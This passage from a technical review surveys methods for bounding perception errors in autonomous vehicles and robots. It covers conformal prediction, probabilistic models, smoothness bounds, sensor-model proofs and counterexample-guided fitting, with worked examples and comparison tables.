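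The effect also appears in simulation. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) replaced the perception of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a random process that switched between detecting and missing the vehicle ahead. Detecting the vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only until it was detected in about 75% of them. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

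But short gaps are not always harmless. When a pedestrian walked across the road, frequent brief losses of tracking kept Apollo from estimating the pedestrian's speed, and it did not brake. So a developer can't treat short errors as safe without considering how the controller uses the percepts.

More recent work also finds that the risk of collision depends on the kind of perception error. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights and inserted perception errors in 9,661 of them. Missed vehicles, blind areas, phantom objects, delays and drifting angles all made collisions significantly more likely. Drifting positions brought vehicles closer together but did not significantly increase collisions.

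### A correction that fails when coverage fails

The run-time correction by Miao and colleagues (2026) tests the coverage assumption in practice. It failed in 12 of 45 unsafe scenarios, and they attribute these failures to gaps in coverage.

The set of possible states comes from a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random. Each query with the same percept draws new weights and returns a possible state, and the states from many queries form the set. Their spread depends on the training data and on assumptions about the weights, and nothing guarantees that the set contains the true state. Miao and colleagues point out that any other method of building the set from data, including quantile regression, would have the same problem.

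Seven of the 12 failures occurred on the left-hand bend, three on the right-hand bend and two on the straight road. Nine involved the same steering rule, a version of the pure pursuit algorithm. In all nine cases, another rule kept the car safe on the same track in the same weather, with the same networks and correction. Either the rules took the car through different states, or some tolerated misses that others did not. Either way, a coverage rate measured with one controller may not be a good guide to safety with another. The training data may also have contributed, since they came from three hours of driving with a safe controller, during which the car probably spent little time near the edge of the lane.

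If the set does not contain the true state, the correction can make the result worse. For example, with the line 0.8 d* + 0.1 and a radius of 2 cm, a car at 1.1 m that receives a percept of −0.7 m moves to 1.24 m without correction. With correction, the inferred offset is between −1.025 and −0.975 m, and acting on the riskier value moves the car to 1.31 m. The neighbouring-lane percept of −2.9 m would give an inferred offset of about −3.75 m, far outside the invariant. The method would then have no state to choose from, but the developer could use this as an alarm.

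### When an unproved assumption is good enough

A strength of the approach is that coverage is an explicit statement about a few numbers, which anyone with a labelled image can test. A single miss refutes it and shows the state and environment in which the assumption failed. A general claim that a network is reliable cannot be tested this way.

Many misses are also harmless. *PEM* (2023), a paper on virtual testing of autonomous vehicles, counts a perception error as critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour. By that standard, M is very strict. For a car at 0.9 m in the example, any percept from −1.5 to 10.5 m keeps the next offset within 1.2 m, but M contains only those from −0.23 to 1.87 m. A percept of 3 m counts as a miss, although it moves the car to 0.3 m, closer to the centre. Since the tester knows the true state for each test image, they can easily compute the next state and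 count separately the misses that take the car out of I.

Li and colleagues' 30 safe landings averaged almost 14 misses each. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* also cites Wang and colleagues' finding that attacks can hide objects from the detector more than 70% of the time without affecting the behaviour of a complete driving system.

The conditional result is enough for finding weak regions, comparing controllers and planning field tests, because a wrong assumption there mostly wastes time. A safety argument also needs evidence about what happens after a miss. In the bicycle model, the car at 1.1 m recovers from eight wrong-lane readings in a row but not from nine, so the developer would have to use recorded drives to show that runs of nine or more are rare enough.

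This is realistic for a slow robot in a greenhouse with fixed lighting, where the developer can list the conditions and a collision would damage a plant. On public roads, the developer can't control the conditions or the people who might tamper with the scene. The argument then needs either a stronger guarantee of coverage or an independent safeguard, such as a second sensor, that limits how long an error can last.

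## Methods that add a coverage guarantee

Predicting a network's behaviour on new images from a sample requires an assumption that links the two. Statistical methods assume that future drives resemble the test drives. Other methods assume that the network's error changes slowly with the state, or that a formula describes how images are formed. These methods can all supply or check the radius around an affine map, but their guarantees differ.

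### A radius from ranked errors

Conformal prediction sets the radius from the errors on data that played no part in the fit. For the strip from 0.9 to 1.2 m, with the fitted line 0.8 d* + 0.1 and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Fit the line to one set of pairs and do not change it afterwards.
2. Collect 300 new pairs and compute each one's distance from the line, s = |z − (0.8 d* + 0.1)|.
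3. Sort the 300 distances from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 301 by 0.9, which gives 270.9, and round up. The radius is the 271st smallest distance.

If the 300 pairs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 301 is equally likely, then the next pair's distance is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore within the radius with probability at least 271/301, or 90.03%. Exchangeability is the only assumption, so the guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors, even if the line fits badly. A bad fit only makes the radius larger.

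*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rank as (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for N pairs and an accepted miss rate α. The extra 1 matters in small samples. In the earlier example, with ten distances from 1 to 30 cm and a target of 85%, quantile regression chose a radius of 12 cm, whereas conformal prediction would choose the tenth distance, 30 cm. For a target of 95%, conformal prediction would need an eleventh distance, but there are only ten, so the radius is infinite.

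The 90% is an average over the sets of 300 pairs that the tester might have drawn. With any one set, the true coverage rate is typically 1.7 percentage points higher or lower. The tester can get at least 90% coverage with 90% confidence by taking the 278th distance instead of the 271st. If the residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, this raises the radius from 16.5 to 17.7 cm.

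To use this result in the method of Hsieh and colleagues, the developer only has to compare it with the largest safe radius. In this strip the safe radius is 1.05 m, so any radius between 18 cm and 1.05 m gives a safe set with the desired coverage. In the strip just left of the lane centre, where the safe radius is 6 cm under one of the requirements, no radius achieves both.

### Bounds that hold for a whole run

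A coverage rate of 90% per image is a poor guide to coverage over a whole drive. Waite and colleagues therefore rank runs instead of images. A run's score for each region is its largest perception error in that region. Each run counts only once, so it doesn't matter how similar its neighbouring images are. This means the method also works for perception systems that smooth their output over several frames.

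If the developer accepts a total risk α across M regions, they assign each region a risk of α/M. The probability that a run exceeds the bound in at least one region is then at most M × α/M = α. Reachability analysis treats the bounds as worst-case errors, so the real run stays within the computed states with probability at least 1 − α.

The test system is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 pixel greyscale image, while the controller receives the true speed. With a total risk of 5% split among seven regions and 1,500 runs for the ranking, each region's bound is the 1,491st smallest score, so at most nine runs exceed it. Splitting the same risk among the 90 time steps instead would require at least 1,799 runs to get any finite bound.

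A genetic algorithm chooses the region borders using 500 other runs, so that the ranking stays independent of the borders. It starts with 1,000 random sets of borders and keeps the better half. It then creates new sets by combining the borders of two remaining sets and changing some at random, and repeats this for 100 rounds. Borders score better if they give low bounds in frequently visited regions and early in the run, because early errors have more time to grow in the reachability analysis.

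In the February 2025 study, which used a track 1.8 units long, the widest set of positions at any time step was 0.115 units across with seven optimised regions, 0.203 with seven equal regions and 0.939 with no division. An existing method whose bounds depend on time instead of position gave 0.225.

In this comparison, the reachable sets start from the middle fifth of the starting positions, but the runs used for the ranking start from all of them. The permitted 5% of failures could all come from that fifth, so the guarantee for those starts alone is only 75%.

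*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) extended the method so that regions can divide several state variables and the risk can differ between regions, as long as the total stays the same. The paper also used more runs to tune the time-based method, which narrowed that method's widest set from 0.225 to 0.177 and reduced the advantage of the region-based bounds from about a half to about a third.

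| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time | Race car, by region | Race car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 7 | None | 9 | None |
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The race car is a one-tenth-scale model that takes a corner using 21 lidar readings (distances measured by laser). For this car, the reachable sets are hardly smaller than with the time-based method, although the proven distance from the wall is about 21 cm instead of 20.

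Computing time is a serious drawback. When the set of possible states overlaps two regions, the analysis has to follow both cases, and the race car's steering rule, which always turns fully left or right, adds more branches. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to limit their number. With a limit of 50 branches, the race car analysis took 74 hours, and the proved distance from the wall fell only to 20 cm. With a limit of 25, it took 49 hours, but the distance fell to 9 cm.

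Both studies measure the distance from the correct value, which amounts to using an affine map with slope 1 and constant 0. The statistical argument doesn't require this map, so the developer can instead fit one in each region, using the same runs used to choose the borders, and rank the distances from its predictions. In the earlier example with four percepts, this would reduce the largest distance from 14 cm to 2 cm.

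An invariant would make the long reachability analysis unnecessary. If the conformal radius is below the safe radius in every region, then with probability at least 95% every percept in a run lies in M and the car stays in the invariant for the whole run. The main obstacle is the number of regions. For the 80 regions of the car's middle grid, a total risk of 5% requires at least 1,599 runs, and each radius would then be the largest error in any of those runs. A few large regions would work better, if the safe radii allow it.

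The guarantee holds only for runs that start in the same way, in the same conditions and with the same controller as the runs used for the ranking. Waite and colleagues blurred the images to show that the method works with noise that was absent from the network's training data. But they applied the same blur to the ranking runs and the test runs, so the experiment does not cover conditions that change after the ranking. A new controller takes the car through different states, so the developer has to collect new runs.

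### Probabilities instead of a set of allowed percepts

A set-valued model excludes some percepts completely, so a rare misreading would invalidate a proof that relies on M. A probabilistic model gives the probability of each percept in each region, and a program called a model checker computes the probability that the system stays safe. A rare misreading then lowers that probability.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, add a coverage guarantee to a perception model for a car that has to brake for an obstacle. The perception system only reports whether it sees the obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate an exact binomial confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin, splitting the total risk equally among the bins.

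This interval describes the average over the bin, but the car may be at the end where detection works worst. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the detection probability over all distances and widen each interval at both ends by the curve's change within the bin. In their synthetic example, the detection probability is 62% at 30 m and 50% at 35 m, so an interval of 54% to 58% for this bin would become 42% to 70%. The PRISM model checker then uses the least favourable probabilities in the intervals.

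The guarantee depends on the true detection probability varying within a bin by no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this was largely the case in their studies and leave the theory to future work. A network that misses the obstacle only between 31 and 32 m would violate the assumption but barely change the fitted curve.

The method was tested with the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. The detection data comprise 181,000 images from 500 drives towards the obstacle. The car crashed in 330 of 500 separate braking tests from 20 m/s. For every bin width tested, the model's range for the probability of safety contained the confidence interval from the braking tests. The range from an older method, which uses no confidence intervals, never contained it. However, the new ranges are wide for large bins. The binomial calculation also treats far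 too many images as independent, since a 5 m bin contains about 4,300 images from only 500 drives.

At the chosen confidence level, the real car is at least as safe as the model's lower bound on safety, provided conditions match those in which the data were collected. The method does not separately account for changes in weather or light, which would require new data and a new model.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues build a separate model for each condition. Their main example is TaxiNet, whose network estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading for the controller that steers it. They divide the aircraft's position and heading into 15 states and count how often the network gives each possible estimate in each state. The network estimates the heading category correctly in 91% of bright images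 but only 54% of dark ones.

The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35° off course in 40 steps. The aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and aligned.

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3% |
| Bright | Dark | 32% |
| Dark | Bright | 37% |
| Dark | Dark | 55% |
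| Mixed data | Mixed data | 31% |

A single model fitted to the mixed data overestimates the danger of taxiing by a factor of ten in bright light and greatly underestimates it in the dark. The affine maps of Hsieh and colleagues average over their environments in the same way.

In a second example, Watson and colleagues model a race car with lidar on a grid of 15 × 17 positions and eight headings, and treat left turns, right turns and straights as the conditions. The car fails if it hits a wall or takes too long. If the probability that it starts centred and aligned is at least 90%, its probability of failure is up to 34% over four left turns and 7% over four right turns.

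Watson and colleagues also derive a rule for light that changes unpredictably. Suppose that, from any permitted distribution of starting states, a period in any of the conditions leads to failure with probability at most ε, and that the aircraft, if it has not failed, ends the period in a permitted distribution again. After k periods in any order, the probability of failure is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

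For bright and dark periods, they prove this with ε = 0.306, which gives limits of 52% after two periods and 84% after five. These are too high to certify anything, but the rule would be useful for a better network because it doesn't require predicting the order of the conditions.

The calculation treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, so it guarantees nothing about a real aircraft unless someone adds confidence intervals, for example with the binomial method of Cleaveland and colleagues. It also covers only changes between the listed conditions, so an unlisted condition such as dusk would need its own data.

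Peper and colleagues use intervals for the probabilities of perception errors. They guarantee, with confidence 1 − α in the data, that a run in the original environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β. For a new environment, they count the perception errors, use Bayesian statistics to derive a range of plausible error probabilities, and compute the probability that these lie within the model's intervals. This probability replaces 1 − α in the guarantee.

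In a synthetic task, an agent had to come within 2 units of a target whose position it could only estimate. The likelihood was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests of the original environment, and 0.00 in ten environments that shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units. The agent's success rate fell from 100% in the original environment to between 2.5% and 51% in the shifted ones. The check therefore detects large changes, but all ten shifts were larger than the target area's 2-unit radius. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments still fitted the model.

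A likelihood of zero shows that the old guarantee does not apply, but it doesn't provide a new one. Even without any change, a likelihood of 0.65 is a weak basis for a safety argument, especially as it is the median over the cells, and some cells have lower likelihoods.

Affine maps and probabilistic models would complement each other. Whether a percept lies in M(x) is a yes-or-no event, like the detection of an obstacle, so the developer could bound its probability in each region. A model checker could then allow any percept after a miss and compute the probability that enough misses occur close together to take the car out of its lane. However, these models draw each percept independently given the state, so the computed probability of an accident will be much too low if the network's misses come in long bursts.

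### Bounding the error between samples

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, make an assumption about smoothness instead of chance. Suppose the perception error changes by at most S for each unit of distance from a sampled state. At any nearby state x, then,

error at x ≤ error at the sample + S × distance to the sample

The four percepts in the earlier example come from states 10 cm apart, so no state in the strip is more than 5 cm from a sampled one.

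| | Distance from the correct value | Distance from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Largest at a sample | 14 cm | 2 cm |
| Steepest change between neighbouring samples | 0.6 cm per cm | 0.4 cm per cm |
| Upper limit for the whole strip | 14 + 0.6 × 5 = 17 cm | 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4 cm |

If the steepest change between the samples were the steepest anywhere, a radius of 4 cm would cover every percept in the strip, which no statistical method guarantees. The fitted line lowers the limit because it removes the part of the error that changes steadily with the offset.

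The difficulty is finding S. Dean and colleagues estimate it from additional samples packed closely around each original one and take the steepest change they observe, Ŝ. They prove that

S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + L ε/τ

where ε is the spacing of the additional samples and τ is the smallest distance from the original sample at which the steepest change may occur. The constant L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states, and it has to come from somewhere else.

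With Ŝ = 0.4, a spacing of 0.5 cm and τ = 5 cm, the bound on S is 0.44 + 0.1 L. If L is 1, the bound is 0.54 and the radius is 4.7 cm. But if the network switches to the next lane, its output changes by 4 m, perhaps within 1 cm of movement. L is then 400 and the radius grows to 2 m. The formula is correct in both cases, but a developer cannot tell from the samples which one applies, because the switch may lie between them. A developer might compute L for the network alone, but L also depends on the camera, which no formula describes.

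The number of additional samples also grows quickly with the number of conditions varied. Ten steps in offset and ten in heading require 100 samples around each original one, and adding ten steps each in brightness and fog raises this to 10,000. Some changes, such as a new road type, are not smooth.

Dean and colleagues design a controller that keeps a system with known linear dynamics close to the states in the training data, where the bound is small, so they do not need the bound everywhere. They demonstrate this on a synthetic example and on a car in CARLA. The guarantee assumes that the image depends smoothly on the state, so it does not extend to a new kind of light or weather.

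### Proofs from a model of the sensor

Sampling becomes unnecessary if a formula describes what the sensor measures. Lidar is the simplest case. If a robot faces a flat wall at x = 5 m and one of its beams leaves at 30° to the wall's perpendicular, the reading is

(5 − x) / cos 30° = 5.77 − 1.15 x

A beam's reading is an exact affine function of the robot's position as long as the beam hits the same wall. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sun, Khedr and Shoukry divide a workspace with straight-sided obstacles into regions in which every beam stays on the same surface, so the sensor is exactly affine in each region. A solver can then analyse the sensor together with the neural network that steers the robot. The workspace's geometry determines these regions and maps, whereas Hsieh and colleagues choose a grid and fit the maps to data.

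The formula holds only for a fixed beam direction. If the robot turns, the angle in the cosine changes and the reading is no longer affine. Geng and colleagues also point out that ray-tracing models miss effects such as reflected lidar rays. Reflections from a glossy wall could therefore invalidate the proof.

Camera images are harder because each pixel shows whichever object is in front. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2024), Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues represent all the images from a range of camera positions by a lowest and a highest value for each pixel. These intervals ignore links between pixels. If the edge of a lane marking may lie on either of two neighbouring pixels, the intervals also allow images in which it lies on both or on neither, so a proof has to cover images that no camera position produces.

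*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) preserves more of these links. The method cuts the scene into separate objects, each with a mask that marks its pixels and a rule for how it moves when the state changes. For Acrobot, a swinging arm with two joints, the upper part rotates about a fixed point, while the lower part rotates and moves with the end of the upper part. For a range of joint angles, the method gives each pixel lower and upper bounds that are affine functions of the movement. It then layers the objects into a complete image and uses CROWN, the tool for bounding a network's outputs, to pass the pixel bounds through the controller.

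The resulting reachable sets are certain to contain every state that the system can reach under this model of the scene. However, the test systems (Acrobot, a pendulum and a pole balancing on a cart) are very simple flat drawings with a few rigid parts. A road scene would need a mask and a rule of movement for every marking, shadow and vehicle. An earlier method for landing aircraft, NNLander-VeriF, also derives exact limits from the camera's position, but Estornell and colleagues note that it allows only one kind of change to the image, a rotation combined with a shift.

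A sensor model offers the strongest guarantee for affine maps. A verification tool could check, region by region, whether the network's output stays within r_i of A_i z* + b_i for every image that the sensor model allows. The LinearizeNN benchmark already includes checks of this kind, with an image generator in place of an exact sensor model. CROWN's bounds on the output are themselves affine functions, so they would also give a piecewise affine model that provably covers the network, without any regression. In both cases the proof extends only to scenes that match the sensor model, so rain or a new road marking requires a new proof.

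### Searching for errors and fitting again

Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare failures. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2021), Ghosh, Pant and colleagues search for them deliberately. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Fit a simple model of the perception system and its errors.
2. Design a controller that is safe for every error the model allows.
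3. Search the simulator for a run in which the real perception system and this controller violate the safety requirement.
4. If the search finds one, add its data and start again. If not, stop.

They tested it on simulated lane keeping and automatic braking. Astorga and colleagues also use counterexamples, but theirs are unsafe percepts that a proposed contract would accept. Ghosh and colleagues look for failures of the real network, as the coverage problem requires.

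The method guarantees safety only for the errors in the final model. If the search finds no failures, there may be none left, or it may have missed them. If the network fails in a patch 1 cm wide and works perfectly everywhere else, nothing guides the search towards that patch. The search is more likely to find a failure when errors grow gradually around it, or when two conditions, such as glare and worn markings, each make the network slightly less accurate.

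With affine maps, the search could look for the state and environment with the largest residual. The examples it finds should influence the radius or the region borders, but not the regression, because a single wrong-lane percept can distort the fit. They should also be excluded from any conformal ranking, which requires a random sample, because deliberately chosen failures would make the network look worse than it is. A sensible order is to search for failures, repair the network or the model, and then draw a new random sample to compute the final radius.

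| Method | Assumption that carries the guarantee | Kind of guarantee | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal bounds by region | New runs come from the same source as the ranked runs, with the same controller | All percepts in a run of fixed length are covered with a chosen probability | Model race car with 21 lidar readings |
| Conservative perception model | Detection varies within a bin no more than a fitted curve | Lower limit on the probability of safety, with stated confidence | Emergency braking with YOLO11 in CARLA |
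| Separate model for each condition | Observed frequencies equal the true probabilities | Upper limit on the probability of failure for any order of the listed conditions | Simulated race car with lidar, on a grid of 15 × 17 positions with eight headings |
| Unified verification and validation | Error probabilities lie within the estimated intervals | Lower limit on the probability of safety, with a separate confidence for a new environment | Mountain Car with camera images |
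| Smoothness bound | The error changes no faster than a known rate | Covers every state near a sample | Car in CARLA with linear dynamics |
| Sensor model | The formula describes the real sensor and scene | Covers every state and image in the model | Robot among straight-sided obstacles; two-jointed arm in a flat drawing |
| Counterexample-guided fitting | The search finds every relevant failure | Safe for the errors in the final model | Simulated lane keeping and braking |
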